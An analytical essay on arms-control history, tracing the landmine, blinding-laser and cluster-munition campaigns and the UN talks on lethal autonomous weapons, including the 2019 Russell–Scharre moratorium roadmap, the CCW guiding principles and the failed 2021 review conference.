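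The broad demand therefore probably achieved more than the protocol's text suggests. It gave most delegations a principle to endorse, and by accepting the narrow wording they kept the United States in. Perry had changed American policy before the conference began, so the protocol partly recorded a decision already made, though it is hard to see why he would have made it that September without the campaign and the approaching conference.

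### Landmines

The same conference failed to agree on landmines in Vienna but reached a compromise in Geneva on 3 May 1996. According to an article on Global Policy Forum's site, every mine had to contain at least eight grams of iron so that detectors could find it, and the rules favoured "smart" mines, which disarm or destroy themselves, over "dumb" ones, which stay dangerous for decades. China, Pakistan and Russia, the main users and exporters of dumb mines, got nine years to comply.

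More than 40 states already wanted a total ban. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996, and at the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked every government to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. This surprised the governments there, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* by Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both in the Red Cross delegation. Only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban at the time, and many diplomats thought the May compromise was the strictest agreement possible.

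The organisers designed the process so that opponents could not stop it. Austria wrote the treaty drafts. In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo that September, while the others could attend as observers. If delegates could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide.

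The possibility of a vote changed the bargaining in Oslo, although Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that none was held. The United States wanted to keep using mines in Korea and to keep a system that scattered anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines. It also wanted a right to withdraw if attacked, or else a long delay before the rules applied. Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of this. The African delegations, some of them from badly mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique, opposed any exception. They made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny the Americans a two-thirds majority. The United States withdrew when it saw that it would lose.

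Delegates rejected other partial rules too. Australia proposed exempting mines that could harm only combatants, but the proposal failed, partly because nobody knew of any such mine. Another state wanted permission to use mines "under exceptional circumstances". The treaty still allowed anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that set them off when somebody tampers with them. Germany wanted thorough checks on compliance, and Mexico resisted. The Red Cross advised governments not to let this dispute hold up the basic prohibition, and delegates settled on annual reports and fact-finding missions. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's speech, 121 governments signed.

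China, India and Russia stayed outside the Ottawa treaty. One senior source told Velin that the treaty's loose rules on definition and verification had alienated those three countries. Other delegates thought that China and Russia would have refused any clear ban, so there was no point in weakening the text for the Americans. The 1996 rules remained in place for the states that stayed out, and took effect in December 1998, according to the UN disarmament office's page *CCW Amended Protocol II*. Ban advocates had not blocked those rules by asking for more, and their disappointment with the rules led directly to the Ottawa treaty.

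The treaty had 162 members by 2017, and Horowitz and Macdonald put world stockpiles at about 50 million mines, down from 100 million in the 1990s. Some governments that refused to join have also largely stopped using mines. But the ban has weakened since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty, citing the Russian threat. Governments have also revived the argument for self-deactivating mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross answers on its newsroom site that these mines often fail to destroy themselves, and that the negotiators of the 1990s deliberately included them in the ban.

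Campaigners repeated the Ottawa method with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration on them at the Convention's third review conference, but Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and they concluded a ban in 2008. The United States and other governments outside the ban then tried to negotiate a weaker protocol in Geneva, which would have prohibited only older models. Supporters of the ban helped to block it because it would have given newer models legal approval. The talks failed in November 2011, leaving the largest military powers with no specific treaty limits on cluster munitions. Days later, Human Rights Watch (2011) told members of the landmine treaty that the influence of the Ottawa and Oslo negotiations had reached Geneva. It is hard to know whether the protocol would have reduced the use of cluster munitions,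 since the draft would have allowed the weapons most useful to modern armies.

### Does the landmine model fit?

Horowitz and Macdonald compared the landmine campaign with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots just before the Group of Experts first met. They attributed the landmine campaign's success to leadership, publicity, arguments from the law of war, and the access to governments that UN meetings provided. The new campaign had copied all of these, but Horowitz and Macdonald expected it to have much more difficulty because of differences between the weapons.

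Governments knew what a landmine was, but some definitions of an autonomous weapon might include homing munitions that armies already used. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost their legs, while autonomous weapons had no known victims. Horowitz and Macdonald thought military value was potentially the most important difference. By the 1990s newer technology could do most of what mines did, except possibly in Korea. Autonomous weapons might react faster and keep working when radio links failed, so a government would hesitate to give them up if its rivals might keep them.

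Events have supported this last point best. States agreed on a definition in September 2026, yet the review conference two months later still gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the lack of a definition was not the main obstacle. The earlier cases also support this point. The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers after deciding it did not need them, and the United States left the Oslo talks partly over Korea, where it thought it still needed mines.

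But campaigners can sometimes change how much military value governments see in a weapon, at least when that value is marginal. The Army had developed laser weapons for about twenty years and had awarded a production contract only weeks before the Pentagon cancelled it. Landmine campaigners publicised studies suggesting that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Changing governments' views is harder when a weapon can keep working despite jamming.

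### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

Three years later, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) asked what the Campaign should do differently. Sauer belongs to the scholars' committee that Sharkey founded. They chose lasers and landmines because diplomats often cite both, and because the two campaigns succeeded by different routes, one inside the Convention and one outside. They compared how campaigners described the problem, whom they mobilised, and where they sought an agreement.

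| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue** | A familiar and frightening injury | Maimed civilians and unusable farmland | "Killer robots", with no typical injury |
| **Actors** | The Red Cross; Sweden and France | More than a thousand organisations; Canada | 160 organisations; 30 states; no leading government |
| **Institutions** | The Convention, by consensus | Separate talks, with two-thirds voting | The Convention, by consensus |

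The Campaign did well on mobilisation, with Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross engaged with the issue, contacts in many capitals, and support from prominent scientists. Rosert and Sauer found its weaknesses in the other two rows. They thought the name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the weapons sound like science fiction, which helped opponents call the talks premature. Lasers had the same problem in the 1970s, when diplomats classed them as "future weapons" and turned their attention to napalm.

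Their most important finding was that autonomy is a function, not a category of weapon like the landmine. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, and an operator may switch it on for one task and off for the next. Campaigners therefore cannot easily divide weapons into forbidden and permitted types, as earlier campaigns did to build public disgust. The wounds also do not show that a weapon was autonomous, whereas a lost leg pointed to a mine and a burned retina to a laser.

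Rosert and Sauer partly acknowledge the limits of their comparison, saying it cannot show which parts of a strategy matter most or which combinations are enough. Both of their precedents ended in a treaty, and without a failed campaign for comparison, it is difficult to tell whether the features the two campaigns shared caused their success.

### How their advice has fared

Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, and to stop relying on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, since better technology might prove it wrong. The laser case gives this advice some support. Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 and 1994 that blinding a soldier was lawful, and the Pentagon gave up the lasers anyway, partly because people found blinding repugnant. But Lodal had also found no military need for the lasers, and governments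 that want autonomous weapons can answer the dignity argument by pointing to soldiers whose lives the machines might save. The dignity argument had little effect on the Group of Experts' 2025 draft, which based its prohibition on the law of war.

Rosert and Sauer also proposed replacing the demand for a ban with a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control. This duty would apply to how people use any weapon, so negotiators would not have to list the forbidden ones. The Campaign had begun to adopt the idea in a 2019 working paper, and later combined the duty with narrower prohibitions. The definition that states agreed on in 2026 also follows Rosert and Sauer's reasoning, because it names no type of weapon.

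Changing the demand did not remove the disagreement. Horowitz and Macdonald had warned in 2017 that governments would argue about the word "meaningful" instead of "autonomous". The 2025 draft recommended its more demanding measures of human control but did not require them. Governments that objected to a ban also objected to a binding duty that would have limited the same weapons. The advice made an agreement easier to write, but it seems to have done much less to make the leading military powers want one.

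Rosert and Sauer's last recommendation was to stay in the Convention and challenge the consensus rule. They pointed out that consensus is a tradition that the Convention's text does not require, so members could in theory vote. They thought it too early to leave Geneva, because only 30 states supported a ban and no influential government was leading them as Canada and Norway had done.

This advice has had the least effect. In 1998, after the landmine talks, Maslen and Herby had already suggested reconsidering consensus, but members were still using it at the review conference of November 2026. Governments that benefit from a veto have no reason to give it up, and they can block the change because the conference normally adopts its procedures by consensus. Even if members adopted a protocol by vote, the gains would be limited, since the outvoted governments could stay out of it, as they stayed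 out of the Ottawa treaty.

Judging by the numbers, Rosert and Sauer's reason for waiting no longer holds. In November 2026 the Campaign counted 98 states as at least open to a treaty, almost twice as many as publicly supported a landmine ban when Axworthy issued his challenge. But being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting a ban, and whether these states should leave Geneva is still disputed.

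## The 2019 roadmap written by opponents and supporters of a ban

In October 2019 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a short policy paper written jointly by supporters and opponents of a ban. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2015 open letter, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, supported a ban. It was opposed by Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the "ethical governor", and Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive. Three other AI researchers, Leslie Kaelbling, Dorsa Sadigh and Bart Selman, were also authors. *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019) opens by acknowledging both that autonomous weapons raise serious legal, moral and strategic problems and that AI could help armies obey the law of war and harm fewer civilians.

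### How Russell came to look for a compromise

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) describes nine years of advocacy. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked him to support its new campaign, warning that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns. He suggested starting with a professional code under which computer scientists would not design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

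He later decided that the stress on accidental harm to civilians was "a strategic mistake". Opponents can reply that machines will become more accurate, and both sides are led to assume that armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. Civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improved if more governments and armed groups used the weapons, more often and against other targets. Accuracy also helps an attacker who means to kill civilians. Rosert and Sauer also wanted campaigners to drop the argument about accidental harm, and to argue from human dignity instead. Russell doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrust each other's morals, and appealed to their self-interest.

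Russell argued at the Convention's 2015 meeting in Geneva that autonomy makes killing scalable. An army with a thousand times as many piloted drones needs far more people to operate them, but autonomous weapons do not have this limit. He imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and whoever launched them could select victims by age, sex or ethnic group. He concluded that these would be cheap weapons of mass destruction and that even the strongest states would be safer without them.

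The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the American and British delegations did not. Russell hoped both countries would eventually treat autonomous weapons as the United States had treated biological weapons. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and spread widely, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969. Robert Trager, a political scientist, disputes the parallel in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a set of replies to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that the major powers could give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons did the same job better, whereas autonomous weapons will probably do things no other weapon can. He recommends trying to stop the technology from spreading first and agreeing on rules for its use second.

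Russell next tried a film, *Slaughterbots*, made with money from the Future of Life Institute. In it, an arms company's chief executive sells tiny killer drones, and unidentified attackers then use them on the US Congress and on university students. The film premiered at the Convention's meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. Russia's ambassador angrily asked why delegates were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

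Scharre criticised the film in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that governments would develop defences against small drones and could keep the drones out of terrorists' hands. Russell and several colleagues replied point by point. In a response that his think tank, CNAS (2018), summarised that February, Scharre observed that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about what will happen, because that depends on politics and institutions. The two men were therefore disagreeing about a forecast, and a temporary pause is easier to agree on when each side expects the evidence to support its own view.

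### What the roadmap proposed

In the first of the roadmap's five parts, the group asked states to consider a five-year, renewable moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using lethal autonomous weapons that target people on foot. During that time, researchers would find out whether such weapons could comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and governments could prepare for a possible treaty.

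The moratorium would not have covered weapons aimed at vehicles or equipment, non-lethal weapons, or research into reducing civilian harm. It would also have allowed a weapon to hunt a particular person whom a human had chosen, within a set time and area. The group listed further exemptions that states might want:

- fixed defences, such as those around a base, under human supervision
- systems that automatically return fire to protect people nearby
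- munitions that deter pursuers for a limited time
- weapons above some explosive weight that target hand-held arms such as rifles

To check compliance, manufacturers could report suspicious bulk purchases of drones, as chemical companies do for certain chemicals. Engineers could also wire a weapon's firing circuit to its remote operator and keep it physically separate from the onboard computer. This would partly answer Anderson and colleagues' objection that a software update can turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one.

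The other four parts were less demanding of governments. Under the second part's principles for human involvement, whoever starts an attack should understand the weapon, the target and the setting well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and should limit its area, duration and types of target. The third part proposed measures against accidental escalation, such as rules for how autonomous systems behave near an opponent's forces. The fourth aimed to keep the weapons from criminals and terrorists, and the fifth called for research on reliability and on sparing civilians.

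Both sides compromised. Russell and Walsh accepted a pause that might end with the weapons in use. They also accepted a test based on whether the weapons perform at least as well as soldiers, which leaves out the argument that a machine should never decide to kill. Scharre accepted that governments should hold back one class of weapon, at least for a while, even though the law of war might permit it. Arkin conceded the least, because he had favoured a moratorium since Heyns proposed one in 2013.

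Seven people who disagreed about a ban wrote the roadmap, and they left the hardest questions open. They could not settle what should happen after the moratorium. They also did not decide whether the moratorium should be a treaty or a promise, which of the listed exemptions to adopt, or where to set the explosive limit.

The exemptions were the weakest part. A weapon that targets a rifle will usually kill the person holding it, so that exemption alone might have allowed much of what the moratorium was meant to stop. Scharre himself had explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) that bans tend to work better when the rule is simple and everyone knows what it covers, a conclusion he drew from comparing past attempts to control weapons, from poisoned arrows to cluster munitions. He also knew from drafting the Pentagon's policy that it is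 hard to turn a principle such as "humans should decide the targets" into instructions for an engineer, who needs to know how long a weapon may search and over how large an area.

### Banning only the small weapons

Russell has also described a private meeting of advocates and opponents of a ban, which he dates to late 2019, at the Boston home of Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who convened it. The participants included AI researchers and experts from the military, arms control and diplomacy. When the discussion seemed to be getting nowhere, they began to consider a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload, ruling out small anti-personnel weapons.

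It is not certain that this meeting produced the roadmap. The roadmap was public by 22 October, when a blogger reposted its opening, so any meeting that produced it must have taken place by early autumn. Russell never mentions the roadmap, and he describes a wider range of participants than its seven authors. But one of the roadmap's exemptions, like the meeting's compromise, depended on explosive weight. The two were probably part of the same effort, and Russell's "late 2019" is either slightly imprecise or refers to a later session.

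The group's precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russia called the conference because one of its engineers had designed a bullet that burst after entering its victim. Its diplomats feared an arms race in a weapon that made wounds worse without any military benefit. The governments they invited agreed not to use explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit that exempted artillery. Russell says the ban holds "at least approximately" today. It doesn't hold fully because air forces have fired lighter explosive shells at aircraft since the First World War. The surviving rule is mainly against using such projectiles on people.

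In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell suggested that the minimum payload might be five or twenty kilograms. Either limit would ban the shoe-polish quadcopter and an autonomous version of Turkey's Kargu-2, a drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive. Israel's Harpy 2, which carries about 23 kilograms, would remain legal under both, as would autonomous tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. The major powers could therefore keep developing the systems they cared about most without fear that a rival would surprise them.

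A minimum weight would mainly limit how many weapons an attacker could transport. A forty-foot shipping container can carry roughly 26 tonnes, so if the smallest legal weapon weighed ten kilograms, a container could hold at most about 2,600, compared with the million that Russell imagined. An attacker could still kill a great many people with 2,600 weapons, but would need hundreds of containers and much more money to match Russell's scenario.

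A size limit would also be easier to check than a ban on autonomy, because inspectors can weigh a drone but cannot see from outside whether it picks its own targets. That advantage shrinks if small piloted drones remain legal. Russell (2022), writing for the World Economic Forum, warned that armed groups could convert civilian drones with open-source AI and that nobody could practically stop the code from spreading. He wanted states to agree on measures against mass conversion, and a size limit would need similar measures to work.

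Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms and terrorism, had argued for a partial ban in Foreign Policy in October 2020. He thought large navies had their own reason to want one, and cited a modelling exercise by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which about half of eight attacking drones got past an American destroyer's defences. But some of those drones were of the same type as the Harpy 2, which Russell's limit would have allowed, so a treaty that protected warships would have to restrict weapons the major powers wanted for themselves.

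Russell called the size limit better than nothing but far from ideal. He argued that governments that banned only small weapons would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing for a lower threshold as they made weapons cheaper and more agile, and a black market would probably appear. He thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they are morally simple. For instance, armies may not use tear gas as a weapon of war, even though many countries let their police use it.

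Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, had tried to keep that simplicity while allowing exceptions. In a 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he supported a ban but acknowledged that autonomy is not a type of weapon, a difficulty Rosert and Sauer later stressed, and that armies could hide its use. His ten-point plan therefore began with the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, and left the definition for later. Campaigners would start with cases almost everyone rejects, such as autonomous weapons that can launch nuclear warheads, and use them to build support for a broad ban. Governments could then add exceptions for missile defence and perhaps for weapons that attack only unmanned submarines. A state that wanted an exception would have to show that it could control the weapon and would take responsibility for its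 use.

Wallach's plan and the roadmap might have allowed many of the same weapons. But if governments could not agree on a weapon, it would stay forbidden under Wallach's plan, while under the roadmap it would become legal again once the moratorium lapsed. This gave ban advocates good reason to prefer Wallach's plan and the military powers equally good reason to refuse it. Wallach offered the military powers little in return except the chance to apply for exceptions.

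### No trace at the UN

The roadmap seems to have had no effect on the UN talks. No UN document or government paper is known to cite it, although a delegate may have mentioned it in a statement. Some of its ideas appeared in Geneva later, including limits on time, area and type of target. The most prominent is a ban on weapons aimed at people, which the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross were still calling for in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). But the Red Cross and others had been developing these ideas independently, and there is no evidence that they took them from the roadmap.

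The roadmap came out too late in 2019 for delegates to take it up in a formal session. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) records that the Group of Experts held its second and last session of the year on 20 and 21 August. By October, the Group had finished its proposals for the November annual meeting.

A proposal in Geneva also needs a government to sponsor it, and the roadmap had none. The states most likely to sponsor it already supported a full ban. The Campaign had adopted its own treaty outline in 2019 (Human Rights Watch, 2020), so it had little reason to promote a five-year pause with a long list of exemptions. Agreement among seven experts did not change the positions of the United States and Russia, which were resisting any discussion of a binding instrument and could each block a decision alone.

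Scientists had little standing in the talks. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief when the talks began, recalls in her reply to Russell that a speaker from the AI company DeepMind was given only 30 minutes and decided the trip to Geneva was not worth it. Kane expected more from public pressure than from further years of debate under the consensus rule.

By 2022 Russell himself had concluded that small-group expert consensus, public campaigning and policy advocacy had all "yielded little progress so far". He was trying to get the professional societies for computing and engineering to take a position, and he expected governments to move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

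## The 2019 guiding principles and the failed review conference of 2021

The Group of Experts first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with a mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Member states had deliberately kept the wording broad. After three years of informal talks, they still had very different views of what problem the weapons posed, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reports that delegates agreed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. They disagreed about whether anything should follow from that.

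### Where governments stood

The Campaign's list of governments that wanted a ban grew from 19 at the end of 2016 to 26 in April 2018 and 30 in October 2019, when Namibia joined. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020) lists the date each government declared its support. The list included no NATO countries and only one European Union member, Austria.

Some of the 30 states counted as supporting a ban gave it only limited or conditional support. China told campaigners that it would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. It also proposed a definition so narrow that much of the equipment it was developing would have escaped the ban, according to Kahn (2021) in the Fortune article *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*. Pakistan, the first state to call for a ban, argued that it needed such weapons against India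 unless a ban covered every country.

Other governments wanted a treaty but not necessarily a complete ban. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted at least 32 states that wished to negotiate new law, including South Africa and the Philippines, which were not on the ban list. In March 2018 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, asked for a binding instrument containing "prohibitions and regulations". According to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate that August to negotiate a treaty guaranteeing meaningful human control. All three were on the ban list, but their proposal left open how much the treaty would forbid.

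France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration. Governments that signed it would agree that people must have the final say over lethal force, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Miriam Struyk of PAX replied that measures short of a binding treaty would be "insufficient to prevent a future of killer robots".

Germany described its aim inconsistently. In autumn 2018 its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, urged the General Assembly to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons". Officials then explained that Germany was not pursuing a ban at that time and wanted a declaration "as a first step", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. ECFR, a think tank on European foreign policy, attributed this partly to Germany's wish for a joint position with France, which would not support a full ban. ECFR described the resulting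 position as "aimed at pleasing everyone".

The United States and Russia opposed new law and gave their reasons in working papers. In November 2017 the United States argued that autonomous weapons could make targeting more precise and so help armies obey the law of war, according to *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, by the West Point lawyers Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy. In March 2019 Russia called for "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms", as quoted in Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). Britain, Israel and France also explicitly rejected treaty negotiations at the April 2018 meeting, though France wanted a declaration.

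According to Wareham and Kantack, by November 2019 the United States and Russia opposed both political and binding measures. If so, the French and German proposal was already unacceptable to the two governments whose support it most needed.

### What the eleven principles contain

In August 2018 the Group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", which appear in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). A year later it dropped the word "possible" and added one more, on how people and machines interact, which became principle (c). The Convention's annual meeting adopted all eleven in November 2019. In brief:

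- (a) The law of war applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
- (b) Humans keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- (c) Interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use is lawful. How much is needed depends on the setting and on the weapon.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
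- (e) States must review new weapons for legality, in accordance with their existing obligations.
- (f) Developers and buyers should consider security against hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the weapons.
- (g) Designers should assess and reduce risks.
- (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold the law of war.
- (i) Policymakers should not treat the machines as if they were human.
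- (j) Measures agreed in the Convention should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.
- (k) The Convention is an appropriate framework for the issue.

None of the guiding principles prohibits a weapon or limits where, for how long or against whom an army may use one. The Group also adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so accepting them did not commit a government to any position in later talks. The principles do not define autonomous weapons, because states still disagreed on a definition. During a late-night session in August 2019, Russian delegates insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of the weapons.

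The guiding principles use the word "control" only once, in the phrase about the chain of command, although human control was the idea on which most delegations had come closest to agreeing. Earlier reports of the Group had used "human control" by itself, but Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the phrase was removed from the 2019 report at the American delegation's insistence, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica. American officials preferred "human judgement", the Pentagon directive's term, and said that people could read "control" in contradictory ways. Britain, Ireland and others suggested substitutes such as "supervision" and "authority", and delegates settled on "human–machine interaction", which can describe almost any relationship between a soldier and a weapon.

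Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Richard Moyes, a founder of the campaign group, goes through the text paragraph by paragraph. Moyes thought principle (a) added nothing, since no state had argued that the law of war did not apply, and that it left out human rights law, which governs force outside armed conflict, for example by the police. Principle (e) repeats a treaty duty in wording that avoids implying that the whole duty binds states outside the treaty. He traced principle (h) mainly to the United States and objected to the word "uphold", which implies that armies already comply and that new technology will help them continue, with no government admitting to a problem that autonomous weapons would solve.

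Moyes did find some value in the list's affirmation that accountability stays with people. He pointed out that some campaigners had themselves blurred this by arguing that machines could not apply the rule of proportionality, which is addressed to humans. Principle (c) tied human involvement to legality, although he called it "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". The criticism is fair, but a text that Russia, the United States and Cuba could all accept was unlikely to contain more.

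### A milestone or a snail's pace

On 15 November 2019, the day of the decision, Maas announced that states had reached "broad international consensus on red lines". The German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019) calls the agreement "an important milestone" and the principles the "first politically binding regulations" on the subject. It also claims that the principles contain many proposals from a draft declaration France and Germany put forward in 2018.

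The same day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Alarm bells ring on killer robots* (2019) that states had agreed to continue the talks "but little else" and that diplomacy was moving "at a snail's pace". The title refers partly to the alarms that rang at the end of the meeting under UN austerity rules meant to prevent late-night talks. The Campaign blamed a handful of military powers, "most notably Russia".

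Germany judged the principles against five years in which governments had agreed on nothing about the use of these weapons, while campaigners judged them against a treaty and the speed at which armies were buying more autonomous systems. Even so, Maas overstated his case, because a red line is something governments promise not to cross, and the text contains none.

Germany had some reason to be satisfied with the new mandate, which states also agreed that November. The previous year's annual meeting had produced seven days of talks for 2019, with "no clear objective", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018). The Group now had to produce recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of a "normative and operational framework" in time for the 2021 review conference. Russia had tried and failed to keep out the word "development".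 It was also the only state to oppose 30 days of meetings over the next two years, citing concern about the Convention's finances, and it got the total cut to between 20 and 30.

The phrase "normative and operational framework" was a compromise. Treaty supporters could read it as meaning law, while France or Germany could read it as meaning a declaration with practical guidance. This allowed everyone to sign, and it delayed the argument about legal form until 2021.

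### The conference of December 2021

The pandemic reduced the time left for talks. Sauer reports that the Group held its first meeting of 2020 late and partly online, and cancelled the second. According to SIPRI, the Group's work that year started from the guiding principles, with governments explaining how they understood them.

Proposals became more specific in 2021. France and Germany outlined a framework in a working paper published by the United Nations (2021). Under it, commanders would define a weapon's mission, including its types of target and its limits in time and space, and would judge for themselves whether an attack was lawful. A committee of technical experts, which the two governments had first suggested in November 2017, would follow new developments. In May the Red Cross endorsed the two-part approach.

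On 2 December, the US delegate, Josh Dorosin, told the Group that a treaty was the wrong course and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. This was close to what France and Germany had wanted in 2017, and American officials had been rejecting political measures only two years before. According to Digital Watch, the Group could not agree on conclusions or recommendations for the conference, so it gave the diplomats a list of options without recommending one.

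The review conference opened in Geneva on 13 December. Many governments wanted it to start negotiations on a binding instrument. Kahn names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states that opposed any legally binding restrictions, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block an agreement. Delegates did not adopt the American code of conduct either.

The states parties extended the Group's work for ten days in 2022. The Group was to consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, "possible measures", taking into account the example of the Convention's existing protocols as well as "other options". Treaty supporters could point to the protocols, which are binding, and their opponents could point to the other options. The American representative called it "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled out no outcome. It did leave every outcome open,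 but this helped states that did not want a treaty more than the others, because they would get what they wanted if the talks produced nothing.

Campaigners were scathing. Noel Sharkey, who had founded the scholars' committee in 2009, called it "a complete failure, a disaster really", and Verity Coyle of Amnesty International called it "a car crash". But Coyle also saw an opportunity for the "60-odd countries" in favour of a ban to start a process elsewhere, without the consensus rule. That number probably includes countries that supported binding rules but not a ban. Kahn lists the Netherlands among the countries that had come out for a ban, but its ministers were much more cautious the following June. The Dutch government (2022) thought it "highly doubtful" that a treaty could be effective without the leading states, and still wanted to work within the Convention.

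Ban advocates also disagreed with each other that month. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had hosted the private meeting on a compromise, told Kahn that the major powers might accept his narrower ban, and that campaigners had made progress harder by grouping small weapons that target people with systems built to attack ships and tanks. Sharkey answered that this was a fringe view, and that the Campaign was just as worried about large autonomous aircraft that could cross an ocean to bomb a target. No government is known to have formally proposed Tegmark's version, so the conference gave no evidence of whether the objectors would have treated it differently.

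### What the middle option achieved

Germany's claim to have shaped the principles is partly consistent with the Group's 2018 report, which summarises the declaration that Germany and France proposed. The declaration would have covered human control over the use of force, human accountability, transparency and reviews of technology. Accountability appears in principles (b) and (d), and reviews in (e). Transparency is missing, and human control appears only in the phrase about the chain of command. France and Germany therefore secured the items that were easiest for other governments to accept.

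Even the eleven principles would probably have appeared in much the same form without the Franco-German proposal. Delegates had agreed on the law of war and on state responsibility at the Group's first meeting, where the two governments began to circulate their ideas. The Group's chairs, first the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill and then Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, were collecting points of agreement anyway. France and Germany added publicity by persuading foreign ministers from dozens of countries to endorse the principles in New York on 26 September 2019, at a meeting of their Alliance for Multilateralism.

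That meeting is also the best evidence that the middle option reduced pressure for a treaty. Article 36 pointed out that the ministers' "political declaration" was the Group's existing text under a new heading, which let France and Germany say they had delivered the declaration they promised. The new introduction was weaker than their original proposal, since in it the ministers called for future weapons to be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control" and did not mention human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) asked whether the framework the ministers wanted meant informal guidelines or a new treaty, and found little agreement. Human Rights Watch's *'Killer Robots:' Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* (2019) urged the same governments to start negotiating a ban.

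The declaration does not appear to have drawn governments away from a treaty, though, if that was its purpose. The Campaign's list of ban supporters kept growing while the proposal was under discussion. Its list of states opposed to new law shrank from twelve in May 2018 to eight in October 2019, as Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden dropped off, though France remained. Some European governments may have seen the declaration as a step towards binding rules, as Germany had described it.

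The proposal also didn't prevent treaty supporters from getting a mandate in Geneva. Even if France and Germany had joined Austria, Brazil and Chile in 2018, the United States and Russia could still have refused, and both were refusing even a declaration. Any damage must have been outside the Convention. A separate treaty process needs a state to lead it and pay for it, as Canada did for landmines, and Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin found that no militarily advanced state that wanted progress was interested in starting one. Germany was a plausible candidate because it had money and a foreign minister who publicly favoured a ban. The declaration probably made it easier for Germany not to lead by giving it something else to work on. But the Dutch argument that a treaty without the main military powers would not achieve much would have held Germany back anyway, and so would its wish to stay close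 to France.

The American change of position between 2019 and 2021 is harder to explain. Growing support for a treaty may have pushed the United States towards a voluntary code, in which case ban advocates helped to produce an offer they did not want. The offer also gave hesitant governments an alternative to a treaty just as the conference was to decide on negotiations, and that may have been its purpose. A simpler explanation is that the Biden administration replaced the Trump administration in January 2021. The three explanations are compatible. The United States launched its own voluntary declaration in 2023.

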